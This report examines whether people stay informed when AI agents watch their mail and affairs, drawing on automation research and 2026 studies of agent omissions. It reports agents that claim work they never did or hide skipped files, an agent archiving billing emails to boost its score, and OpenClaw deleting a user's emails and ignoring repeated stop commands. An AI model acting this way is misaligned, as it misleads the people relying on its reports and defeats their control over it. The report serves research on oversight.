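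The averages may also hide opposite reactions. On Pielot and Rello's day without notifications, participants agreed more strongly both that they kept turning on the phone to look for missed notifications and that they had forgotten to check it for long periods. One left their phone at work. If half the people in a trial check their phones more and half forget about them, the average barely changes. Even so, the explanation remains in doubt, because the people who check more ought to be the ones who fear missing out, and the Amsterdam researchers looked for that pattern and didn't find it.

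A second reward for checking a phone is the occasional message. According to the summary of the Indian experiment, pigeons that got food for only some of their pecks went on pecking longer after the food stopped than pigeons that had got it every time. That could be why the people with no notifications kept unlocking their phones about as much as before. If so, they did it out of habit, whether or not they felt worried.

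### Software that watches blood sugar

Automated insulin delivery is a better model of handing over the job of keeping watch than these phones, which weren't watching for anything. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can make their blood sugar dangerously low, sometimes while they are asleep. Without automation, they have to measure their glucose, count the carbohydrates in each meal and work out doses every day. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose, software calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Users of hybrid systems still have to enter their meals. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) studied a fully closed-loop system, which doesn't require this.

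In one small trial, 37 people aged 60 or over spent 16 weeks with a hybrid system that dosed insulin automatically and 16 weeks with a pump and sensor that left the dosing to them. They could see their glucose readings in both periods, so the trial isolates the effect of automation fairly well. *Patient‐reported outcomes in studies of diabetes technology*, a review, reports that with automatic dosing they felt less distressed about their diabetes, in particular less powerless, and trusted their glucose monitoring more.

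According to *Ageing well with diabetes*, another review that covers the trial, participants spent no less time with low blood sugar, so the relief did not come from having fewer lows. They did spend less time with very high readings, which may have been a comfort. They also knew which system they were using, which makes any improvement in their feelings harder to interpret.

Other comparisons are less clear. The review of patient-reported outcomes also includes a 12-week South Korean trial with 104 people, in which satisfaction with treatment rose about as much with a sensor and pump alone as with automated dosing. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* covers young people whose blood sugar had been above target. They scored 56 for fear of low blood sugar with the automated system and 60 with their usual care. For distress, they scored 63 with the automated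 system and 72 with usual care. Both differences favour automation, but either could be due to chance.

The young people's written comments were more positive than those scores. They described less effort and less overall worry, 82% were happy to have the system control their glucose, and 95% would recommend it. Still, they had expected more, and their ratings on a questionnaire about the system fell from 81 out of 100 beforehand to 70 afterwards. Some complained of disruptive alarms, and 27% thought the software responded poorly to their glucose levels, especially high ones.

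Studies without a comparison group tend to give the most encouraging results. *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®* (2026) found that adults who switched to this automated insulin delivery system had less fear of low blood sugar and less distress, but no change in general well-being. *Comparison of AID users and non-users regarding glycemic control and diabetes distress* cites an earlier study in which people felt less powerless, less burdened by managing their diabetes and less distressed about low blood sugar after three months. People who switch because they want the system may be pleased with it for other reasons, but the worries that fell are the ones automation should reduce.

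One would expect sleep to benefit most, since a person can't watch anything while asleep. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, an observational study of one system, reports better sleep, but it also cites earlier studies in which such systems made no difference to sleep or made it worse. Alarms may be part of the reason. With an alarm, a person doesn't have to set a clock to check their glucose during the night, but the alarm itself may wake them.

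The randomised evidence suggests that handing over the dosing somewhat reduces distress for some users, and there is little sign that it makes people more afraid. In the phone trials, by contrast, taking the alerts away reliably increased the fear of missing something.

### What changes when the watcher is an agent

A morning digest resembles the three-batch schedule, but Fitz and colleagues delivered every notification and changed only the time, while Helen gets ten lines out of 200 messages. Their result supports sending her reports at set hours, but it doesn't show whether she will feel calm about the 190 or so messages she never sees. They also didn't test one batch a day, which leaves more time for a change of school hours to go unnoticed.

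Suppose instead that her agent contacts her only when it judges something important. If she didn't know about the agent, this would feel like the condition with no notifications. Because she does know, silence is supposed to mean that nothing needs her attention. Unlike with a phone that rings for everything, she can rely on that silence only as far as she trusts the agent's judgment, because the agent also stays silent when it wrongly judges a message unimportant.

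The insulin systems also judge what matters, and people seem to live with that quite well. However, a pump responds to a single quantity, with limits that doctors and patients can agree on in advance, and its user can check the reading at any time. If the software does badly, the readings show it within hours, but no sensor measures how much a school newsletter matters to Helen. People with diabetes also hand over a tiring and dangerous job that they could never take a break from, so they have more to be relieved of than someone who only skimmed their inbox before.

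Pielot and Rello's participants often feared offending people by replying late, and silencing their notifications made this worry worse. An agent could relieve much of that worry by replying for its owner or telling people when to expect an answer. The owner might then worry about what the agent had said.

Checking would probably work differently too. Someone who opens a muted phone can see whether a message has come, which settles the question for the moment. Opening the digest settles less, because the doubt is about what the agent left out. If Helen checked the inbox herself, on most days she would find nothing and feel better, but now and then she would find something the agent should have told her about. If people respond to this as the pigeons did to food, a fairly good agent could keep its owner checking for a long time, because these occasional finds would reward her just often enough.

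## Why do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

People lose track of an automated system mainly because watching a machine do a job keeps them much less informed than doing it themselves. Their attention moves elsewhere and their knowledge goes out of date, so when something fails, they have to step in without knowing what led up to it. Researchers learned this by studying plant operators, pilots and students in laboratories, mostly long before AI agents handled anyone's mail, and they still disagree about parts of it.

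### What people learn by doing the work

When Helen paid her own internet bill, she had to open it, read the amount and type it in, so she would probably have noticed an extra $15 without trying to monitor the price. Now that her agent pays the bill, she has to check the amount deliberately.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes the same loss among people who run industrial plants. She argues that someone controlling a plant by hand remembers what they concluded from the readings, such as where the temperature is heading and what they will have to do about it, rather than the readings themselves. A person who only watches the plant run itself doesn't build up this detailed picture.

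Experiments give this some support. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people found it harder to recover from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. One of the researchers, the engineer Mica Endsley, had run a related experiment with a colleague in 1995, in which a computer program helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The more the program had done for them, the worse their awareness and recovery were, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for each (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Endsley and her colleague thought the most likely reason was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

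In the 1999 experiment, awareness tended to rise with the amount of automation, so a loss of awareness can't be the only reason people recover badly.

### When the system usually works

People who mean to keep watching an automated system can still lose track of it because they have other things to do. Researchers call it complacency when people check such a system too little because it normally works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that this happens when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

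The word is unfortunate because it suggests laziness, when checking less may be sensible. If Helen's agent has handled her mail correctly for three months, an evening spent going through the inbox will probably turn up nothing, and she has children to put to bed. But the agent could get worse, for instance because the school has moved its announcements to a new app, and she would have to check to find out.

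The same review covers automation bias, in which people lean on an automated aid in place of their own judgment. They make an omission error when they do nothing because the aid raised no alert, as Helen would if she stayed at work because the agent never mentioned the early school closing. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, as she would if she approved a fake invoice because the agent listed it among the bills due. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and teams are prone to it too. So it might not help much if Helen's husband read the same digest.

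Partly automated cars seem like a good everyday test, because the car steers and keeps its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies that disagreed. Some had found that drivers looked away from the road far more often with the automation on, but others had not. Some had found a poor level of mental workload, while others had found about the same level as in ordinary driving.

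A single drive also can't show how attention changes over months, as the driver gets used to the car. That change matters more for Helen, who may read every line of her digest in January and barely glance at it in March.

### Watching for something rare

People are bad at keeping watch over a system for long periods, even when it is their only task. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose hand moved in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

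*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories where people had to detect a signal that came about 30 times an hour. In one, their detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call or a half-hour break did help, and so did telling people how well they were doing. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

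Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, although recent work casts doubt on this. They may instead want more evidence before they report a signal, or they may stop looking for a while as their minds wander.

Helen reads her digest for two minutes a day, so there is no reason to expect her attention to fade the way people's did in Mackworth's sessions. The rarity of mistakes probably affects her more. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, people looked at rows of six disks and had to say whether one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people caught a smaller proportion of them and also raised fewer false alarms. They seem to have become less willing to say that a disk was larger. Someone whose agent makes one serious mistake a month will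 probably be similarly reluctant to conclude that something in its reports is wrong.

Bainbridge concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults and that plants need automatic alarms to do it. But someone still has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Plants had also tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reading a digest requires even less, because the reader doesn't have to write anything.

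### Stepping back in

When automation fails, the operator has to take over, but Bainbridge points out that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects repeatedly. After long enough spent watching, an expert may perform like a beginner. Factual knowledge fades too. Yet operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, and the job then calls for more skill than usual.

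The operator also lacks context. People running plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry hasn't had that time, and acts on whatever they can see immediately.

Automation can hide a problem while it grows. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings steady, so the operator sees no change until the controller can't compensate any further. An agent could similarly hide a growing disagreement between Helen and her landlord. It might answer his first three letters about a damaged floor competently and politely, then pass her the fourth, which gives her until Friday to pay or dispute the bill. She would have to read a month of correspondence before she could answer, and she might find that the agent had already conceded something she would have contested.

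Some operators seem to have wanted to avoid this position. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night crew went back to running things by hand unless a manager was there.

She also worried that later generations of operators would lack the experience of those in her day, who had once run their plants by hand and still drew on what they had learned. Helen is like those earlier operators, since she knows that her car registration comes up for renewal because she used to renew it herself. Someone who has had an agent since leaving school may not know what to ask about.

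### Does more automation make failures worse?

If these mechanisms are right, people should do better as a system takes over more of their work, until it fails, and then they should do worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this prediction, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for "degree of automation".) The main evidence for it is a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and used rank correlations to show how results changed as automation increased:

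| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The benefit of automation is better established than its harm to situation awareness. Situation awareness fell with more automation in only five of the 11 experiments that measured it, while it didn't change in four and rose in two.

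The harm looked much greater when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do. Across six experiments, the correlation between this shift and performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of them seem to have measured that performance, so the figure is uncertain. If it holds, it matters whether Helen's agent shows her the landlord's letter or answers it. Choosing the answer herself would keep her familiar with the dispute, even if the agent found and summarized the letter.

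Critics doubt that these results apply to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One put military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation on anything it measured. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that ranking systems by their level of automation is itself a faulty idea. Nobody in the audience at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling said they found such levels useful when a speaker asked.

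Jamieson and Skraaning also drew on their own experiment, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports it in full. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power station's control room, with different amounts of automated help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. Their workload and their performance when something failed did not show the expected effects either.

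Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automated system that guided crews through the procedures never did, and a system built to help with faults might well help people deal with a faulty valve. Awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, which they could know without knowing the current values. There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, and operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

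The first objection is strong because the crews never faced the situation the prediction is about. The last is weaker because people can feel out of touch without performing badly, and the crews did not perform measurably worse. Wickens and colleagues conclude only that the question remains open for complex work.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning returned to the first objection, using three aviation incidents to argue that researchers have defined failure too narrowly. Automation can work exactly as its designers intended and still cause trouble, for example when a faulty sensor gives it wrong information. This wider definition suits personal agents. In the version of Helen's story where the school sent its notice on paper, the agent correctly handled everything it received.

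### Causes or labels

Some safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker, object to the concepts of complacency and situation awareness because explanations that rely on them can be circular. If an investigator concludes that Helen was complacent, or had lost situation awareness, only because she missed a notice, that conclusion can't explain why she missed it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2008 that situation awareness is distinct from performance because researchers can measure the two separately. For example, they can stop a flight simulation, blank the screens and ask the pilot for the plane's altitude. A pilot may not know the altitude even when flying well.

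This defence works less well for complacency, which researchers have often inferred from people's failure to notice something. To avoid circular reasoning, they need to record what people looked at or specify a process that would produce the behaviour. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* takes the second approach, using a computer simulation built from simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of how steadily the automation performs and of occasionally handing control back to the person. According to the paper's summary, researchers had known when complacency occurs but had lacked a strong psychological theory of it. The critics were therefore partly right about the explanation, but the decline in checking is well documented.

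### A household is not a control room

The critics of the lumberjack effect accept that it may hold for simple tasks that students can do after a few hours of training. Helen is more like those students than like a licensed reactor crew, because she has never practised taking over from her agent. Nobody has tested whether she could.

Training may matter more as agents get better. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise on real faults. Ordinary drivers of partly automated cars already face this problem. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws on the experience of airline pilots to propose minimum training for drivers. Pilots needed to know more about how their automation worked than Casner and Hutchins had expected, and the automation often introduced distractions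 that pilots had to manage.

A plant operator also has only one process to understand. Its temperatures and pressures affect one another, so knowing some of them helps the operator understand the rest. Helen's affairs are mostly unrelated. What she knows about the lease doesn't help her understand the dentist or the school, so she has to learn about each one separately. Most of them need her attention only a few times a year, which leaves long gaps in which to forget.

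Helen also has no set time for monitoring, whereas an operator has a fixed shift during which the plant is their job. She reads her digest between other things and skips it on busy days. The laboratory experiments tested people who had been seated in front of a display and told to watch it, so the results may underestimate how much Helen would miss.

Her position is easier in other ways. Bainbridge thought people could not judge a computer that had been brought in because it made better decisions than they could, but Helen is still the best judge of what matters to her and could usually spot a bad decision if she saw it. She also has more time to respond. Some reactor faults leave only seconds, whereas a landlord's letter normally leaves days, which she can use to catch up if the agent shows her the letter when it arrives.

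## How often do agents leave something out, and do people notice?

No one has published an omission rate for the personal agents people use at home. Tests of similar systems suggest that agents leave things out often enough to matter, and that people tend not to notice unless something visibly fails. In the closest test, on one man's real mail, the best AI model ignored 3 of the 68 emails that needed action, and a small model ignored 25. When programmers checked an agent's code for hidden mistakes, more than half of the mistakes remained, mostly in code the programmers were confident about.

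### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* has the largest collection of agent failures, drawn from complaints on Reddit. Researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user had not wanted. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

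Some of these failures could hide an event from the user. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent reported actions it had never taken. One user found that an agent had skipped one of the 15 files it reported updating. In 4.2%, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-undo action without asking. In 15.4%, the largest category, it kept running without making progress, which can look like work to the user.

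These are shares of complaints, not failure rates. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks went well. As with the Reddit posts about OpenClaw, people may write mainly about what annoys them, and failures they never discover aren't counted. The communities lean heavily towards programming, and none of the 23 categories covers an agent that read a message and didn't mention it.

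The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. How often a type of failure came up on Reddit was unrelated to how many of those users had encountered it (rank correlation of 0.03).

### Errands in a simulated world

Giving every agent the same tasks makes it possible to measure how often each one leaves something out. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, did this with Fo, the agent that returns Megan Roszak's online purchases. All five researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo.

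The researchers built a simulated world of businesses such as shops, clinics and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and phone line, and simulated people who wrote back. On 104 errands, they measured whether the agent finished the job despite setbacks, such as a discount that appeared only in the shopping cart. Another 60 tasks contained traps. In one, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they have not approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. Each agent attempted every task three times.

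| Agent | Errands finished | Trap runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% |

Claude, GPT and GLM are general AI models, which here had Fo's tools but only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user.

Fo's lead is weak evidence that it is the better agent, because Wajo's staff made Fo, wrote the tasks and designed the traps. OpenClaw also had fewer tools. AI models did some of the grading, and nobody had measured how well they agreed with human graders. Fo left 29% of the errands unfinished, and this result is more convincing because it is unfavorable to the company that designed the test.

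Some of the agents' behavior could lead to a missed event. When a user put off a decision until after the weekend, a general model would just reply, or offer a reminder without setting one. When shipping costs pushed an order over budget, the model would pay and report the excess afterwards.

Fo also left things out, and its safeguards caused some of these omissions. To protect privacy, it removed details from outgoing messages. Most of the time, the user had asked it to share those details, such as travel dates, so recipients sometimes lacked information they needed. Fo also couldn't reach its owner's task list from an email thread once an outsider had joined, so it couldn't add a supplier's reply to the list.

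These errands all began with a request, so the test says little about messages that arrive unasked, like the one from Helen's school.

### Mail that never gets through

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tests how well different systems handle incoming mail. Lucca, an independent researcher, built Foyer, an agent that reads his Italian and English mail and decides whether to draft a reply, create a task or ignore the message. He labelled 231 of his emails, starting from labels that AI models suggested, and found that 68 needed a reply or a task. He then worked out what each system would have done with the emails.

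| System | Ignored, of the 68 that needed action | Unimportant emails left in the inbox | Needless tasks created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier trained on his labels | 12 (18%) | 4 | 2 |
| Same classifier, made more cautious | 7 (10%) | 33 | 3 |
| Nimble v4-max, a model built for such decisions | 8 (12%) | 19 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general AI model | 3 (4%) | 40 | 19 |
| Tev1 0.8B, a small model on his own computer | 25 (37%) | 40 | 11 |

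Except for the small model, which did badly on every measure, the systems that ignored fewer important emails bothered him more. These results, from real mail, show the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Helen faces with her 200 messages. A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. The classifier was right 90% of the time about whether an email was noise, compared with 81% for Gemma, but it ignored four times as many emails that needed action.

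With three misses in a sample of only 68 emails, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Which emails count as misses is also debatable. Two other people labelled 60 of the emails from scratch and hardly agreed with Lucca about which ones needed a reply. Their agreement with him was 0.15 and 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If other people can't tell which emails Lucca would want to answer, an agent will have trouble too.

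The systems also saw only the first 1,500 characters of each email, or about 250 words, and this limit may matter just as much. Helen's school put the new collection time in the fourth paragraph of a newsletter, which could easily fall after the cutoff.

There seems to be no similar count from 2026 for summaries. An agent can include an email in a summary but leave out the sentence that mattered, so Helen's digest could fail in that way as well as by omitting whole messages.

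An agent's goal may also lead it to leave things out. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a test in which an agent sorted mail for a fictional product manager. The agent was told to forward anything from customers and flag anything financially significant. It was also told that it would score better the more of the manager's attention went to core work, and that messages about billing complaints would count against it. The agent archived all four billing messages that it should have forwarded or flagged.

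One example can't show how often this happens, and the researchers set up the conflict deliberately. But a company could accidentally create the same conflict if it judged its agent by how rarely the agent interrupted people.

### Reports that claim too much

People might cope with omissions if agents were open about them. To test whether agents are, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 AI models to review folders of documents or code (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). Every folder was small enough for the models to process in full. The researchers compared each agent's final report with a log of what it had read. They had also planted defects in the files to see whether skipping files made a difference.

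| What happened | Runs, of 1,140 | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| It skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of the runs, and in 80% of those runs they hid or denied the gap in their report. The test was lenient, because an agent only had to see one line unique to a file to be counted as having looked at it. Agents that admitted to skipping files let their users know to look again, but they also missed the most defects. This was partly because agents admitted to skipping files most often when reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were hardest to find.

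Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agents' work. They made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, and a morning's mail is probably easier to get through than a code repository. Still, more capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose the files they had skipped, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. A digest that ends with "nothing else needs your attention" makes the same kind of claim as these reports, and Helen has no log to check it against.

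Agents also give customers false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. When agents failed at a task, they told the customer it was done in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. Because the agents usually succeeded, these false reports occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail tasks.

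For telecom tasks, the figure was only 3% of failures. Advani suggests this may be because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though other differences between the tasks could also explain it. Helen can check whether her internet works, but she may not find out for weeks that a refund never came.

Having another AI model check the agent's work did not help much. Advani had five models judge from the transcripts whether the tasks had succeeded. Even the best model would have picked out the false success from a pair of one real and one false success only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

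### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In the best-known incident with a personal agent, the agent lost its owner's instruction. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, then Meta's director of AI alignment, posted about what OpenClaw had done to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a shorter summary. According to her account, which Willison quotes, her instruction got lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and Willison also quotes her as writing that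 she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails. Yue's own messages suggest that it did delete some. In a screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent replies "I violated it" after she tells it that it had been deleting her emails without approval.

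A later experiment makes her explanation more plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

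In tests with other kinds of task, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, and generally kept fewer as sessions got longer. That fits Yue's experience with her two inboxes, and it means testing an agent on a small amount of mail may be falsely reassuring.

Yue noticed because the agent was posting its commands to a chat while she had her phone in her hand. If it had run overnight, she might not have noticed anything wrong until she needed one of the missing emails. The agent couldn't have warned her that it had lost her instruction, because it had no record of the instruction after compaction.

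### Programmers who thought the code was fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) ran the most direct test of whether people catch an agent's hidden mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they had realised only later how little they were checking. One started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

In the main experiment, 36 people who knew Python each had a coding agent write six short functions. They had a list of requirements for each function and could read, edit and run the code. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality.

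The agent's code was correct for two of the six tasks. For another two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. For example, a billing function that was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

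Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory checks, but often the extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the problem. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero.

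In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but missed the defect, and in another four they recognised it but failed to fix it, so they still handed in faulty code.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were very small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which casts doubt on the idea that people will learn to supervise agents just by using them.

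The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. They also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. One participant said an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Helen never gets this kind of feedback, so her position is more like that of participants in the first round. But some participants put in little effort because the tasks didn't matter to them, and Helen might check her own rent more carefully.

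### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correctly completed task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers attribute this to a single success restoring people's trust, which would fit older research on why monitoring declines when a system usually works.

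The group with a correct task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before an obvious one. If a success only restores people's trust, they should go back to fixing about 39%, but they fixed 9%. Chance seems likely to account for part of the drop.

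Overall, having seen an obvious defect made no difference: participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after one. (The counts for the two groups add up to 37%, so one of the published figures seems to be slightly off.)

If the effect is real, it is a problem for people whose agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose Helen catches her agent listing the rent as paid when it isn't. She reads the next digest closely and finds nothing wrong, because most digests are fine. After that, she may be no more alert than she was before she caught the error.

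### Seeing only what the agent looks at

People can also miss things while they watch an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with dark patterns, web designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item in a shopping cart. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on such websites by themselves. For another eight tasks, they supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, by watching recordings they could pause or skip.

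Participants mostly did better when supervising than when working alone. According to the paper's text, they improved on 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows higher avoidance for 10, the same for four and lower for two. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which they avoided 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone.

Operator probably helped participants avoid some of the dark patterns. The researchers had chosen it because it was the best of six agents at avoiding them, and it paused to ask for confirmation at sensitive moments. Participants also tended to stop a task whenever the agent did something unexpected, so they could avoid a trick without noticing it.

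Participants saw less of the websites when they supervised the agent than when they did the tasks alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one of them said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the site that the bags might be too small. When asked about dark patterns, participants said they had noticed none in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

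That difference is small and self-reported, and each task had only about a dozen people in each condition. The interviews are more convincing because participants described what they had overlooked. They overlooked these things while watching the agent's screen with nothing else to do. A digest shows Helen even less of what her agent passed over.

In the study, the same people were often both better protected and less aware. Someone whose agent avoids most problems may have fewer bad outcomes than before but know less about what was on offer.

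### What users remember

If people notice only some failures, they will overrate their agents when asked how well they work. The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* shows that forgetting adds to the problem. Researchers began by asking the 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had failed at a task. Only 36 described a specific failure, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure.

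The researchers then showed each participant descriptions and examples of five types. Each type was familiar to at least one participant from experience. Excessive flattery was the most striking case. Nobody had brought it up unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Flattery is hardly serious, so people may not have thought it worth mentioning. But it is also visible in every conversation, unlike a message that an agent read and dismissed.

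Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious types as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated acting without asking and reporting actions never taken as both serious and hard to notice.

This correlation is between participants' opinions, and nobody tested whether they would notice these failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. They may also have rated some failures as serious because those failures would be hard to notice, in which case the correlation is weak evidence of how much harm hidden failures do.

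People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen did. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people who had the failure without noticing it will say they haven't experienced it, so the experienced group includes only people who noticed.

### Does feeling informed mean being informed?

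On this evidence, people's sense of being informed is a poor guide to whether they are. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed the silent defect were on average only slightly more confident than those who left it in, at 4.30 against 4.12 out of 5 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate.

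People had some idea of how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

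Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they caught as on those they missed (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Part of the difference is time spent fixing the defects, but it still suggests that Helen would learn more from asking herself how long she had looked than how sure she felt.

Using an agent every day doesn't guarantee that its owner will notice errors either. Before Lucca's experiment, Foyer had been showing him a label for each email, such as "request" or "update". When he checked the labels on his 231 emails, 28% were right, while calling every email an update would have been right 57% of the time. Lucca had built the system himself, but he described the problem as "invisible until someone counted". The 28% is not the labels' everyday accuracy, because he had chosen the emails partly by those labels.

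The programmers and Lucca could check the agent's work against a list of requirements or the emails themselves. Helen has only the digest, so she would feel just as well informed if it left out the school's announcement.

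## What happens to bills, contracts and notices that people stop watching?

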